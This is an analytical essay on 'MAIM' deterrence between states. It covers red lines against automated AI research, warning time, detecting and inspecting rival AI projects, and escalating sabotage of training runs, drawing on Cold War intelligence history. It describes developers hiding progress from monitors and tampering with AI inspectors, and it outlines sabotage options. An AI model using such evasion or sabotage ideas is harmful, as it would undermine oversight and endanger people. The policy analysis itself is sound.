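Before a state can threaten a rival's AI project, it has to decide what it is forbidding. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "destabilizing AI projects", but an engineer could not tell from that phrase when to stop. A usable red line has to come early enough for other states to respond, and they have to be able to tell when a project has crossed it. The line also has to permit ordinary AI, since a government that would lose its chatbots and coding tools has little reason to accept it.

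### Four candidates

The main development that MAIM's proponents want to forbid is an intelligence recursion. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks drew the line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. This line covers the process that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, and a company could sell AI products for years without starting that process. Abecassis objects that the line is set at about the last point when anyone could react. MAIM permits an AI that writes software without supervision, and such an AI may already be close to one that does AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One of them, at a frontier company, thought that a model that is really good at coding is almost able to do AI research.

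Another option is to forbid particular capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology alongside autonomous AI research. Such a limit is based on the harm itself, regardless of how a developer arrives at it. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) likewise argues that the United States should assess Chinese AI by what it can do rather than by how far it trails American systems, though he is writing about risk assessment, not sabotage.

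Developers may already have reached some of these lines. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves reported in 2025 that some systems without safeguards beat experts on numerous virology tests. Remler judges that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. No government has publicly treated either as grounds for an attack. Abecassis explains why developers can easily cross such lines by accident. A company trying to build the best programming model will probably also improve the model's abilities in hacking and AI research, and it cannot predict by how much. It can then add abilities after the main training run, through extra training or better software tools.

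A limit on the size of training runs or data centres would be easier to define. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. By 2026, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The paper also uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run of a fixed size would achieve as much after two years as one nine times as large does today, and after three years as much as one 27 times as large, so the limit would have to keep coming down.

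Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale, so a cap on computing power may also limit the gains from better algorithms. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping beyond some point without more computing power, and a cap would hold capabilities down even if the research continued. A cap on single training runs would still miss experiments, which use much of AI companies' computing power. A cap on whole data centres would cover the experiments, but it would also cover every customer service that runs on the same machines.

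Abecassis would draw the line even earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI needs. Chip factories are few and easy to spot, and a ban on new ones would come well before any recursion. He accepts that this policy would hold back advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits. It would also not affect chips already in use. Governments would probably need a treaty to share the burden, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want a deterrent that can start without one.

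| Red line | Early enough? | Recognisable from outside? | Leaves ordinary AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Only if the recursion is slow | Poorly, because it depends on how much people still do | Yes |
| Named dangerous capabilities | Doubtful, since developers may have reached some already | For released models, yes; for models in internal use, poorly | Partly, because general-purpose models acquire them anyway |
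| Size of training runs or data centres | Yes, if the limit keeps falling | Fairly well for buildings, less well for what runs inside them | Not for the largest services |
| Advanced chip production | Yes | Well | No |

The red lines that are easiest to recognize are the least closely tied to the danger they are meant to prevent. A forecaster interviewed by Field and colleagues thought this unavoidable: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. The researchers they interviewed were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems in applying them. One former lab researcher complained that a line drawn too early would obstruct useful work, while one drawn too late would not help when it was needed.

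### How much warning a line has to give

Warning time is the time between when a developer crosses a red line and when it gains a decisive advantage. A threat of denial can work only if warning time is longer than other states need to detect the crossing, decide what to do and carry out an effective attack.

Suppose detection takes three months, the decision to attack one month and the attack another. The line must then come more than five months before the decisive advantage. A recursion that takes six months leaves one month to spare, but one that takes six weeks would finish before foreign intelligence services were halfway to detecting it.

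Hendrycks and colleagues want states to begin with quiet sabotage and escalate only if that fails, which could use up the spare month. If a month of quiet sabotage fails and the next attempt takes another month, a six-month recursion will have finished by the end of the second attempt. A government could save time by placing its sabotage tools in advance or by authorising an attack before a rival crosses the line, but deciding in advance leaves less opportunity to notice that the intelligence is wrong.

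Drawing the line earlier also gives a rival more time to respond. If the line comes four months before the recursion starts, even the six-week recursion gives the rival about five and a half months of warning, which leaves a margin of less than two weeks. But the rival would then be threatening a project that is still doing what today's AI companies do.

Deterrence also depends on how quickly the developer thinks it can finish. Suppose it sees a 20 percent chance of getting superintelligence within five months, and believes that any attack after that would certainly succeed. With the figures in the earlier example, a gain of 100 and a lost investment of 10, any chance above about 9 percent makes the attempt worthwhile. Even an attack that is certain to succeed would therefore fail to deter the developer, because the attack might come too late.

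### Weeks, months or years

Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and to be noticeable while it happens. Abecassis replies that others think one could plausibly move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days or weeks, and answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. Yet in the same article they warn that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting research at machine speed. Their argument requires a recursion fast enough to alarm governments but slow enough to interrupt, and only a fairly narrow range of speeds meets both conditions.

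The tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration falls near the edge of that range. If the speedup holds steady, then in the five months its rivals take to respond, a project makes as much progress as it would have made in about four years at the old pace. Nobody knows what four years of progress would bring, so it is unclear whether that would already be decisive.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more exact way to think about the speed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They measure the strength of this loop by multiplying three quantities:

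- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. If it is less than one, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips. The product can also change, so a period of acceleration may not last.

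In this model, full automation of AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. New ideas may become harder to find, or the automated researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. A state that treated full automation as its red line could therefore attack a project whose self-improvement was about to stall anyway.

Delays inside the research process limit the speed too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay before one improvement helps with the next, because a successor takes time to train, evaluate and deploy. If that takes two months, a six-week recursion is too short for one full generation, and its gains would have to come from changes that need no new model. This is a reason to doubt the shortest estimates, although AI researchers might find ways to shorten the delay.

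Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to automate AI research. Most of those whom Field and colleagues interviewed at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The sample was small and not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Interviewees who knew Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism there about intelligence explosions. This evidence is even weaker, but if Chinese officials share that scepticism, they may see no reason to stop a recursion of their own or to fear an American one.

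### Crossing a line by degrees

Abecassis borrows the term "salami slicing" from territorial disputes, where it describes a state advancing in steps so small that none seems worth a war. AI research may advance this way without anyone planning it, because each new model does a little more of the work than the last. The figures published in 2026 show how hard it would be to tell when a line like Hendrycks's had been reached.

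In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a measure of how much its model Claude contributes to the company's AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured areas had reached AL5.

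Anthropic already has the fleet that Hendrycks describes, if his example is read literally. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its busiest internal platform at any one time in August. The company lacks full automation, and a company could stay short of that for a long time. If one person approves each new model before the agents put it to use, the process stays just short of AL5, even if that person understands little of what they are approving. That person's signature would also satisfy a rule that scientists proposed in Beijing, which Field and colleagues quote: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval."

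In the same month, OpenAI announced in a post titled "Research acceleration" that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, so this is clearly short of a recursion. However, OpenAI is measuring its own progress against its own definition.

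Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop can yet sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Given their other estimates, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from getting no clear benefit to reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, while meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers probably exaggerated.

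They call this a very rough calculation, and small changes in it matter. It assumes, for instance, that doubling the growth of research effort doubles the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If the return to research were twice as large, the threshold would be just under 8 percent, which the 9 percent estimate already exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that AI's effect on research is increasing.

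If only fully autonomous AI research is forbidden, none of these figures shows a violation. But if the United States and China had agreed that AI must not lead a quarter of any company's AI research, Anthropic would have crossed that line by August 2026. A rival that needed five months to respond would then strike in January 2027, when the share might be far higher. To strike by August, it would have had to start preparing in March, when the most recent known figure was below 1 percent.

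It would also have had to get that figure without Anthropic's help. Anthropic published its measure voluntarily and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A company that expected to be sabotaged once its figure reached 25 percent would have good reason to publish nothing, or to classify borderline work as collaboration.

Even a company's own staff can find it hard to tell how close they are to automating AI research and development. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examines how Anthropic assessed the risks of such automation in February 2026. METR found that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Claude, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Public tests are even less help to a foreign government. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that these tests cannot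 show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

The self-sustaining feedback loop would make a better red line than full autonomy in one respect, because it is closer to what states fear. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress can start to accelerate by itself while people are still doing some of the research, so a ban on full autonomy might come too late. But enforcing a line based on the loop would require data that companies rarely publish, including how they divide their spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Two governments using different estimates could honestly disagree about whether the same project had crossed the line.

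### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour, and Hendrycks and Khoja think tax law is fragile partly because it avoids such words. They agree that a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" would be too vague to guide anybody. But they think governments could start with a rough line around recursion and clarify it by discussing new developments as they arise.

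A vague line has some advantages. It may keep developers further from the limit, since a developer that knows exactly where the limit is can stop just below it and prepare to cross it quickly. The state making the threat also avoids committing itself to attack over a trivial violation.

A cyberattack on the power grid is a poor comparison, though, because everyone would recognise an attack that blacked out half the United States, and the uncertainty is about how Washington would respond. With AI research, it is uncertain whether the forbidden act has happened. Courts make the word "reasonable" workable by ruling on one case after another, and people can appeal before they suffer anything irreversible. No court could rule, before China attacked, on whether an American company had done forbidden research.

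If developers don't know exactly what would trigger an attack, they have reason to test the limit. A developer could let AI lead 26 percent of its research, then 40 percent, then 60, and take each month without an attack as permission to continue. The longer this went on, the more arbitrary it would seem for a rival to object at 70 percent after tolerating 60.

An unclear line also makes mistaken attacks more likely, and a developer that fears one has less reason to hold back. The 9 percent threshold in the earlier example assumes that staying below the line is safe. Suppose instead that a developer that stays below it still has an even chance of being attacked by mistake and losing 10, as it would in a failed attempt. Restraint is then worth minus 5, and the developer will attempt the forbidden project if its chance of success is above about 4.5 percent.

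Talks could reduce both problems, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. But talks take time, and according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. Governments may therefore still be discussing one model when a company is already using a newer one. A state would do better to define the forbidden act precisely and limit any vagueness to how it would respond.

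### What nuclear weapons offered

Nuclear programmes gave governments better markers than AI development does. An atomic explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, and in 1949 American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test within days. However, a test comes too late to serve as a red line for preventing a bomb, because the country already has one.

Enriched uranium provides an earlier marker. Power reactors generally use uranium containing 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount that makes a bomb possible. Governments could use such figures to estimate how much warning they would have. American officials calculated that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran would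 lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, numerical limits did not stop Iran from raising its uranium enrichment in steps, reaching 60 percent in 2021. But everyone could at least describe each step in the same units and argue about whether it warranted a response.

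Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, mainly to keep the chips away from terrorists. Chips are the closest thing AI has to a stockpile that outsiders can count, but counting them is much less informative than counting weapons-grade uranium, because that uranium has few civilian uses while most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has also stayed roughly the same. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed to train a given AI model falls by two-thirds annually.

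## Detecting a forbidden project

A government that has chosen a red line still has to find out from abroad whether a rival has crossed it. During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies badly misjudged how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had until they obtained photographs. Detecting a forbidden AI project would be harder, because much of what matters in AI research would not be visible in photographs.

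### What a foreign state can see

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines during construction. The size of the power supply gives a rough upper limit on how many chips a site can run, and trade records and company accounts give some idea of how many its owner has bought.

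It is much harder to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and its owner can switch between the two without altering the building. A better algorithm may exist only as a few pages of code. Unreleased models and the share of research that AI has automated are hidden too. To learn any of this in time, a foreign government needs to hack a network, intercept a conversation or find an employee willing to talk. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit on data centres or chip factories, but a ban on recursion would depend mostly on spying.

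### Arnold's argument

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold set out the problem most fully in an article for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He worries that under MAIM, an intelligence mistake in either direction could be catastrophic. The United States might see China stockpiling high-end chips, conclude that it was racing ahead and sabotage its data centres, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture, allowing China to reach superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it.

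Arnold expects such mistakes partly because governments are likely to watch the wrong things. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise computing power, chips and data centres, but new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed for considerably less than American companies were spending and released in January 2025. Its release shocked financial markets and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

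The DeepSeek example is a little weaker than it looks. DeepSeek had published a detailed account of the model underlying R1 weeks earlier, so anyone who read it closely had some warning. R1 also roughly caught up with the best American systems without overtaking them. But DeepSeek wanted people to know what it had done, unlike a company that feared sabotage.

Rapid progress would leave less time to correct a mistake. A government with alarming but incomplete intelligence can wait for more or attack at once, but it could lose everything by waiting. Its rival knows this and therefore has a reason to strike first. Arnold thinks these fears could escalate until each side attacks because it expects to be attacked.

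Intelligence services also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, and others in Europe, many with staff and computers spread over several sites. He thinks China has the easier job, because security in Western labs is so poor and the Chinese state faces few restraints on surveillance at home. But Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly, which lets Americans study them. Few of these labs could afford the hardware for a recursion, though, so the list to watch closely is probably much shorter.

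Spying can raise tensions. An agent who copies a lab's research notes to see how close it is to superintelligence also steals knowledge that could help build it, and the victim cannot tell whether the purpose was to measure its progress or to take its research. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information, since a developer that fears sabotage has strong reason to make its progress look slow.

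In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman doubts that rival great powers will have good enough intelligence to tell when one of them is about to reach superintelligence, or when a self-improvement loop has properly begun. This challenges a common assumption that a great power will recognise the threshold just before its rival crosses it. Rehman contrasts this with 1949, when American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive samples from the first Soviet atomic test. There will be no comparable physical sample to collect from the first superintelligence. Even in 1949, some senior Americans did not want to believe the evidence, and Rehman expects people to recognise superintelligence only gradually, while they argue about whether a given system counts.

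Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but here too they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

MAIM does not create governments' ignorance about rival AI projects, but it affects how they respond to it. A state that overestimates a rival's project will probably spend more on its own if it has no plan for sabotage, but if it is committed to MAIM, it has promised to attack. Such errors were less dangerous under MAD because each side had so many warheads that it could misjudge the other's stockpile by a few hundred and still be sure that both could retaliate.

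### How often an alarm would be wrong

Suppose that American intelligence has an indicator that a Chinese company has crossed the line, perhaps a sudden shift of computing power from customers to internal research. The indicator catches 80 percent of real crossings, but it also goes off in 10 percent of innocent cases. Before looking, analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that the company has crossed the line. In 1,000 such cases, they would get these results:

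| | Line crossed | Line not crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 95 are false, or about 70 percent. Innocent cases are 19 times as common as crossings, so even a fairly small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. A state that attacked at every alarm would hit an innocent project about seven times out of ten and would still miss one crossing in five.

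Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the indicator has an independent 10 percent chance of misfiring each month, a project that never crosses the line has a 72 percent chance of setting it off at least once in a year. Its managers would gain little safety from restraint.

Analysts could wait until a second indicator flags the same case. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, both would flag 32 of the 50 crossings and 9 or 10 of the 950 innocent cases, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be false. But analysts would miss 18 crossings instead of 10. The errors would probably also overlap in practice, because a big new commercial product could increase a company's chip purchases, power use and hiring at the same time.

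If an alarm means a 30 percent chance of a crossing, an attack that is sure to work is worth making when the harm it would prevent is more than about 3.4 times the harm it would cause. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would be 100 times as bad as the consequences of attacking would attack even without an alarm, because 10 of the 865 quiet cases are missed crossings, a chance of about 1.2 percent. For leaders who believe the most frightening accounts of superintelligence, better detection therefore matters only if it can show almost beyond doubt that a project is innocent.

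### The Soviet bomb

In 1949 American intelligence missed a real threat, the first Soviet atomic bomb. Steury (2005) traces the estimates in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have the bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949. According to Burr (2009), CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced the test.

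The analysts underestimated the Soviet bomb programme because they relied on an estimate of how much uranium ore it could get. Geological surveys from before the war suggested that the Soviet Union had very little good ore. The United States and Britain had taken control of rich sources elsewhere, and export controls covered the equipment for processing it. But a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only use for that much calcium at that purity was making uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough for up to 60 tons of it. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union did not have the ore for a programme that size. In fact it was mining deposits in the Urals for which the West had no direct evidence.

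A government could make the same mistake with chips today if it measured China's progress by its supply of the best ones and trusted export controls to keep that supply low. A company that uses better algorithms to get more out of poor chips resembles the Soviet engineers, who learned to use ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one. The Soviet Union could move faster because it had spies and German scientists and knew that a bomb would work. A country trying to catch up in AI has similar advantages.

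American intelligence did much better at detecting the explosion itself. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, according to Burr, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. Those false alarms did little harm because the response to an alert was to investigate. After the 112th, the Air Force sent up more planes, Britain flew its own, the navy examined rainwater and two laboratories analysed the debris. By the time Truman made his announcement, 20 days after the first trace, scientists had concluded that the bomb contained plutonium and had dated the explosion to within a few days.

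MAIM requires a state to catch a project before it is finished, and American intelligence misjudged the Soviet bomb project at that stage. American analysts did better at confirming the Soviet test afterward, but a state would have trouble repeating that success with an AI project. An explosion leaves debris that several laboratories can test independently, and a few weeks of checking made little difference because the Soviet Union already had its bomb. In a six-week recursion, 20 days of checking would use up nearly half of the warning time.

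### Bombers, missiles and photographs

In the 1950s American intelligence made the opposite error and overestimated the Soviet bomber force. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the Soviet Union flew the same ten heavy bombers over the reviewing stand six times at an air show in July 1955, and Americans used the display to estimate how many it was building. The US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of the new Bison bombers.

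The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, proved the Air Force wrong in the summer of 1956. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* records eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain between 20 June and 10 July, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* reports that the flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them.

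The photographs corrected the count of existing bombers before they corrected the forecasts. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a note by the president's son, compares two later estimates. In 1957 the intelligence agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960, but a year later they expected 100 to 200.

Missiles caused a bigger scare. The Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In 1959 American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In the CIA history *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird attribute this overestimate to Soviet secrecy and deceptive announcements, limited intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the missile tests. U-2 spy planes stopped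 flying over the Soviet Union after one was shot down on 1 May 1960, but Corona spy satellites replaced them within months.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, attributes the change to good coverage of more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. Even so, two of the five confirmed or possible sites were in places the agencies had not previously suspected. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. Bird and Bird call the missile gap "merely a product of ignorance" and say the real gap favoured the United States.

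These mistakes were expensive, with about a dozen American weapons programmes getting new or faster funding after the Soviet successes of 1957, but they did not lead the United States to attack anyone. If it had been committed to destroying the Soviet missile force once it passed 100 launchers, the 1959 forecast would have implied an attack in 1961, when the force had 25 launchers or fewer.

Some of this experience applies to AI. Data centres, like missile sites, are large and fixed and take a long time to build, so photographs can limit a government's error in estimating a rival's total computing power. The analysts of 1961 also reasoned that they would notice a major building programme well before the missiles were ready. The US Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles of its own, gave the highest and least accurate figures in both cases. An AI company that sells to its government or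 wants looser rules has a similar interest in an alarming estimate of Chinese progress.

Other successes depended on analysts being able to count missiles. A launcher has one purpose, and ten launchers are more dangerous than one. Analysts recognised the sites partly because they looked like the ones at the Soviet test range. A data centre looks the same after a recursion starts inside it, and its owner could start one overnight in a building that foreign analysts had counted years before.

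### Open Skies

President Eisenhower had first tried to get his photographs by agreement. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Soviet leaders rejected the plan, known as Open Skies, as a cover for spying. The U-2 flights began a year later without their permission.

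At the end of the Cold War, NATO members and former Warsaw Pact members revived the idea in the Treaty on Open Skies, which they signed in 1992 and which took effect in 2002. It let them fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory at short notice and share the pictures. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

Hendrycks and colleagues use Open Skies as a precedent for openness between AI rivals, but its history is discouraging. The superpowers could not agree on it when they most needed it, and they got their information mainly from satellites, which required no one's consent. In their 1972 arms control agreements, they did promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. A similar promise about AI would mean tolerating some spying inside one's own companies, which is much more to ask than tolerating a satellite overhead.

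### Location checks, inspections and AI inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to supplement espionage with ways to verify what a rival is doing. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that research since the original paper had given an "early yet promising picture" of how such verification could work.

One method uses the speed of light to check where AI chips are. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers narrows down the area. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, called for location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia said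 it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

These measures are mainly useful against smuggling. They might reveal that chips sold to a company in Malaysia are in China, but not what the chips are computing. They also help the United States far more than China, since American companies design most of the chips and Chinese intelligence has no comparable access to chips in the United States.

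Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more by counting the chips, comparing the electricity used with the work declared and examining records of what the chips had been running. The superpowers have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. But they only had to look for objects the size of a missile. To find out whether AI is doing a company's research, an inspector has to read code, experiment logs and perhaps staff messages, all of which a rival would want to steal. The United States and China have no agreement that lets either inspect the other's AI data centres.

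Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI examine the code and commands inside the facility and report only whether the project was complying. The two governments could agree to erase the AI after each visit, whereas a human inspector would remember what he had seen.

In the earlier example, suppose that such an inspection follows every alarm and is right 95 percent of the time. It would confirm 38 of the 40 real crossings and wrongly implicate about 5 of the 95 innocent projects, so the share of false accusations would fall from 70 percent to about 11 percent. However, about 2 percent of the cleared projects would still be guilty, which is too many for a government that puts the stakes at 100 to one.

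A bare verdict from an AI inspector is also hard to check. If the AI reports a violation, the accusing government cannot tell whether the AI has misread an unusual experiment. If it reports none, that government has to trust that its rival did not tamper with the inspector or do the forbidden work in another building. Both governments would have to examine the inspector's software beforehand and agree on what counts as a violation. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist and might not exist until AI has already passed critical thresholds. This delay may be hard to avoid, because an AI that understands frontier research well enough to judge it may be close to being able to do it.

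### Winning transparency through threats

Inspections require the rival's consent. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the prospect of a maiming attack gives a state the leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on espionage alone. David Abecassis of MIRI calls this circular. The state threatens to attack if its rival crosses a line, but it cannot monitor that line without inspections, and it can get inspections only if the threat works.

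Abecassis says a state unable to find a rival's hidden project could threaten targets it can already identify, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. He says this seems to be unprecedented, and he thinks states would have reason to resist such blackmail. He also thinks any transparency won this way would need very close scrutiny.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the circularity indirectly. Deterrence can begin with spying and sabotage that each state can carry out alone, and develop into international verification later. Governments will not hurry to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and the need to maintain deterrence would give them one. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat a refusal to negotiate as a sign of hostile intentions.

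This breaks the circle if espionage is good enough to make the first threats believable. It need not be very good if a state responds to an alarm by asking for an inspection, since a false alarm then leads to a visit instead of an attack. A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when fewer innocent developers refuse. In the example, 40 of the 135 alarms are real. If every guilty developer refuses an inspection and one in ten innocent developers does too, about 81 percent of the refusals come from guilty developers. If half of the innocent developers refuse for fear of losing their secrets, the figure falls to 46 percent. Inspections that protect secrets would therefore make a refusal much stronger evidence, although a guilty developer could still accept an inspection if it had a second data centre unknown to the inspectors.

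## Being able to stop a rival's project

If a government has good evidence that a rival has crossed its line, it must be able to stop the rival's project. For deterrence to work, the rival must have believed beforehand that the government could do so. Hendrycks and colleagues think capable states could already cripple one another's AI projects. Most of their critics expect sabotage only to delay a project. That is a much weaker threat, since superintelligence that arrives five months late may be worth almost as much to its owner.

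### The rungs of the ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that an attacker may have to start there anyway, because it cannot be sure which methods work until it tries them.

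A spy who copies a model leaves the original running, so espionage doesn't interrupt a rival's project. It can still shrink the rival's lead, and for that reason a commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article counted it as arguably a kind of maiming attack. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. But theft doesn't reduce the danger that somebody loses control of the AI, since it gives the same model to a second government, which is probably in just as much of a hurry.

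Covert sabotage means secretly interfering with the development of a model. Abecassis expects developers to notice, because they track a model's performance closely during its main training run. They can then return to a version saved before the sabotage began. If they notice three weeks after it begins, they lose about three weeks of training, plus the time it takes to find the cause. The investigation could take longer than the repair, particularly if managers start to suspect their own staff. Even so, this only delays the project. To stop it, the saboteur would have to find a new way in after every discovery.

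An overt cyberattack might destroy both work and hardware. Abecassis doubts it would reach most of the hardware. An AI industry uses different kinds of machines that belong to different organisations, and an attack that works on some may not work on others. Operators who see equipment failing can also switch the rest off. He therefore expects a slowdown here too.

A physical attack does damage that the rival can't undo by restoring a saved file. Its main limitation is that the attacker may be able to reach only part of the rival's computing power. A physical attack also can't be passed off as an accident, so the attacker has to be ready for the victim's response.

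Broader hostilities extend to targets unrelated to AI. They would end the project only if the rival government gave it up or lost the war. Some governments might well give it up, but they would be yielding to punishment, since the project itself could still have succeeded.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

No state is known to have attacked another's frontier AI project to stop it. Several have attacked nuclear programmes, and those attacks give some idea of how long the effects of sabotage last.

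On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor outside Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq never replaced the reactor, but Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium, a route to the bomb that did not need one. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and started one because of it. Defenders of the raid think that Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway and that Israel gained valuable years. The secret programme continued for most of a decade, until Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 and the United Nations inspections that followed put an end to it. The inspectors were surprised by its size.

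Israel had a more lasting success in September 2007, when its aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert, probably with North Korean help. No evidence has emerged that Syria built another. Syria had relied on foreign expertise for a single large facility, and it fell into civil war less than four years after the strike. The United States and China would be far better able to restart an AI project after an attack.

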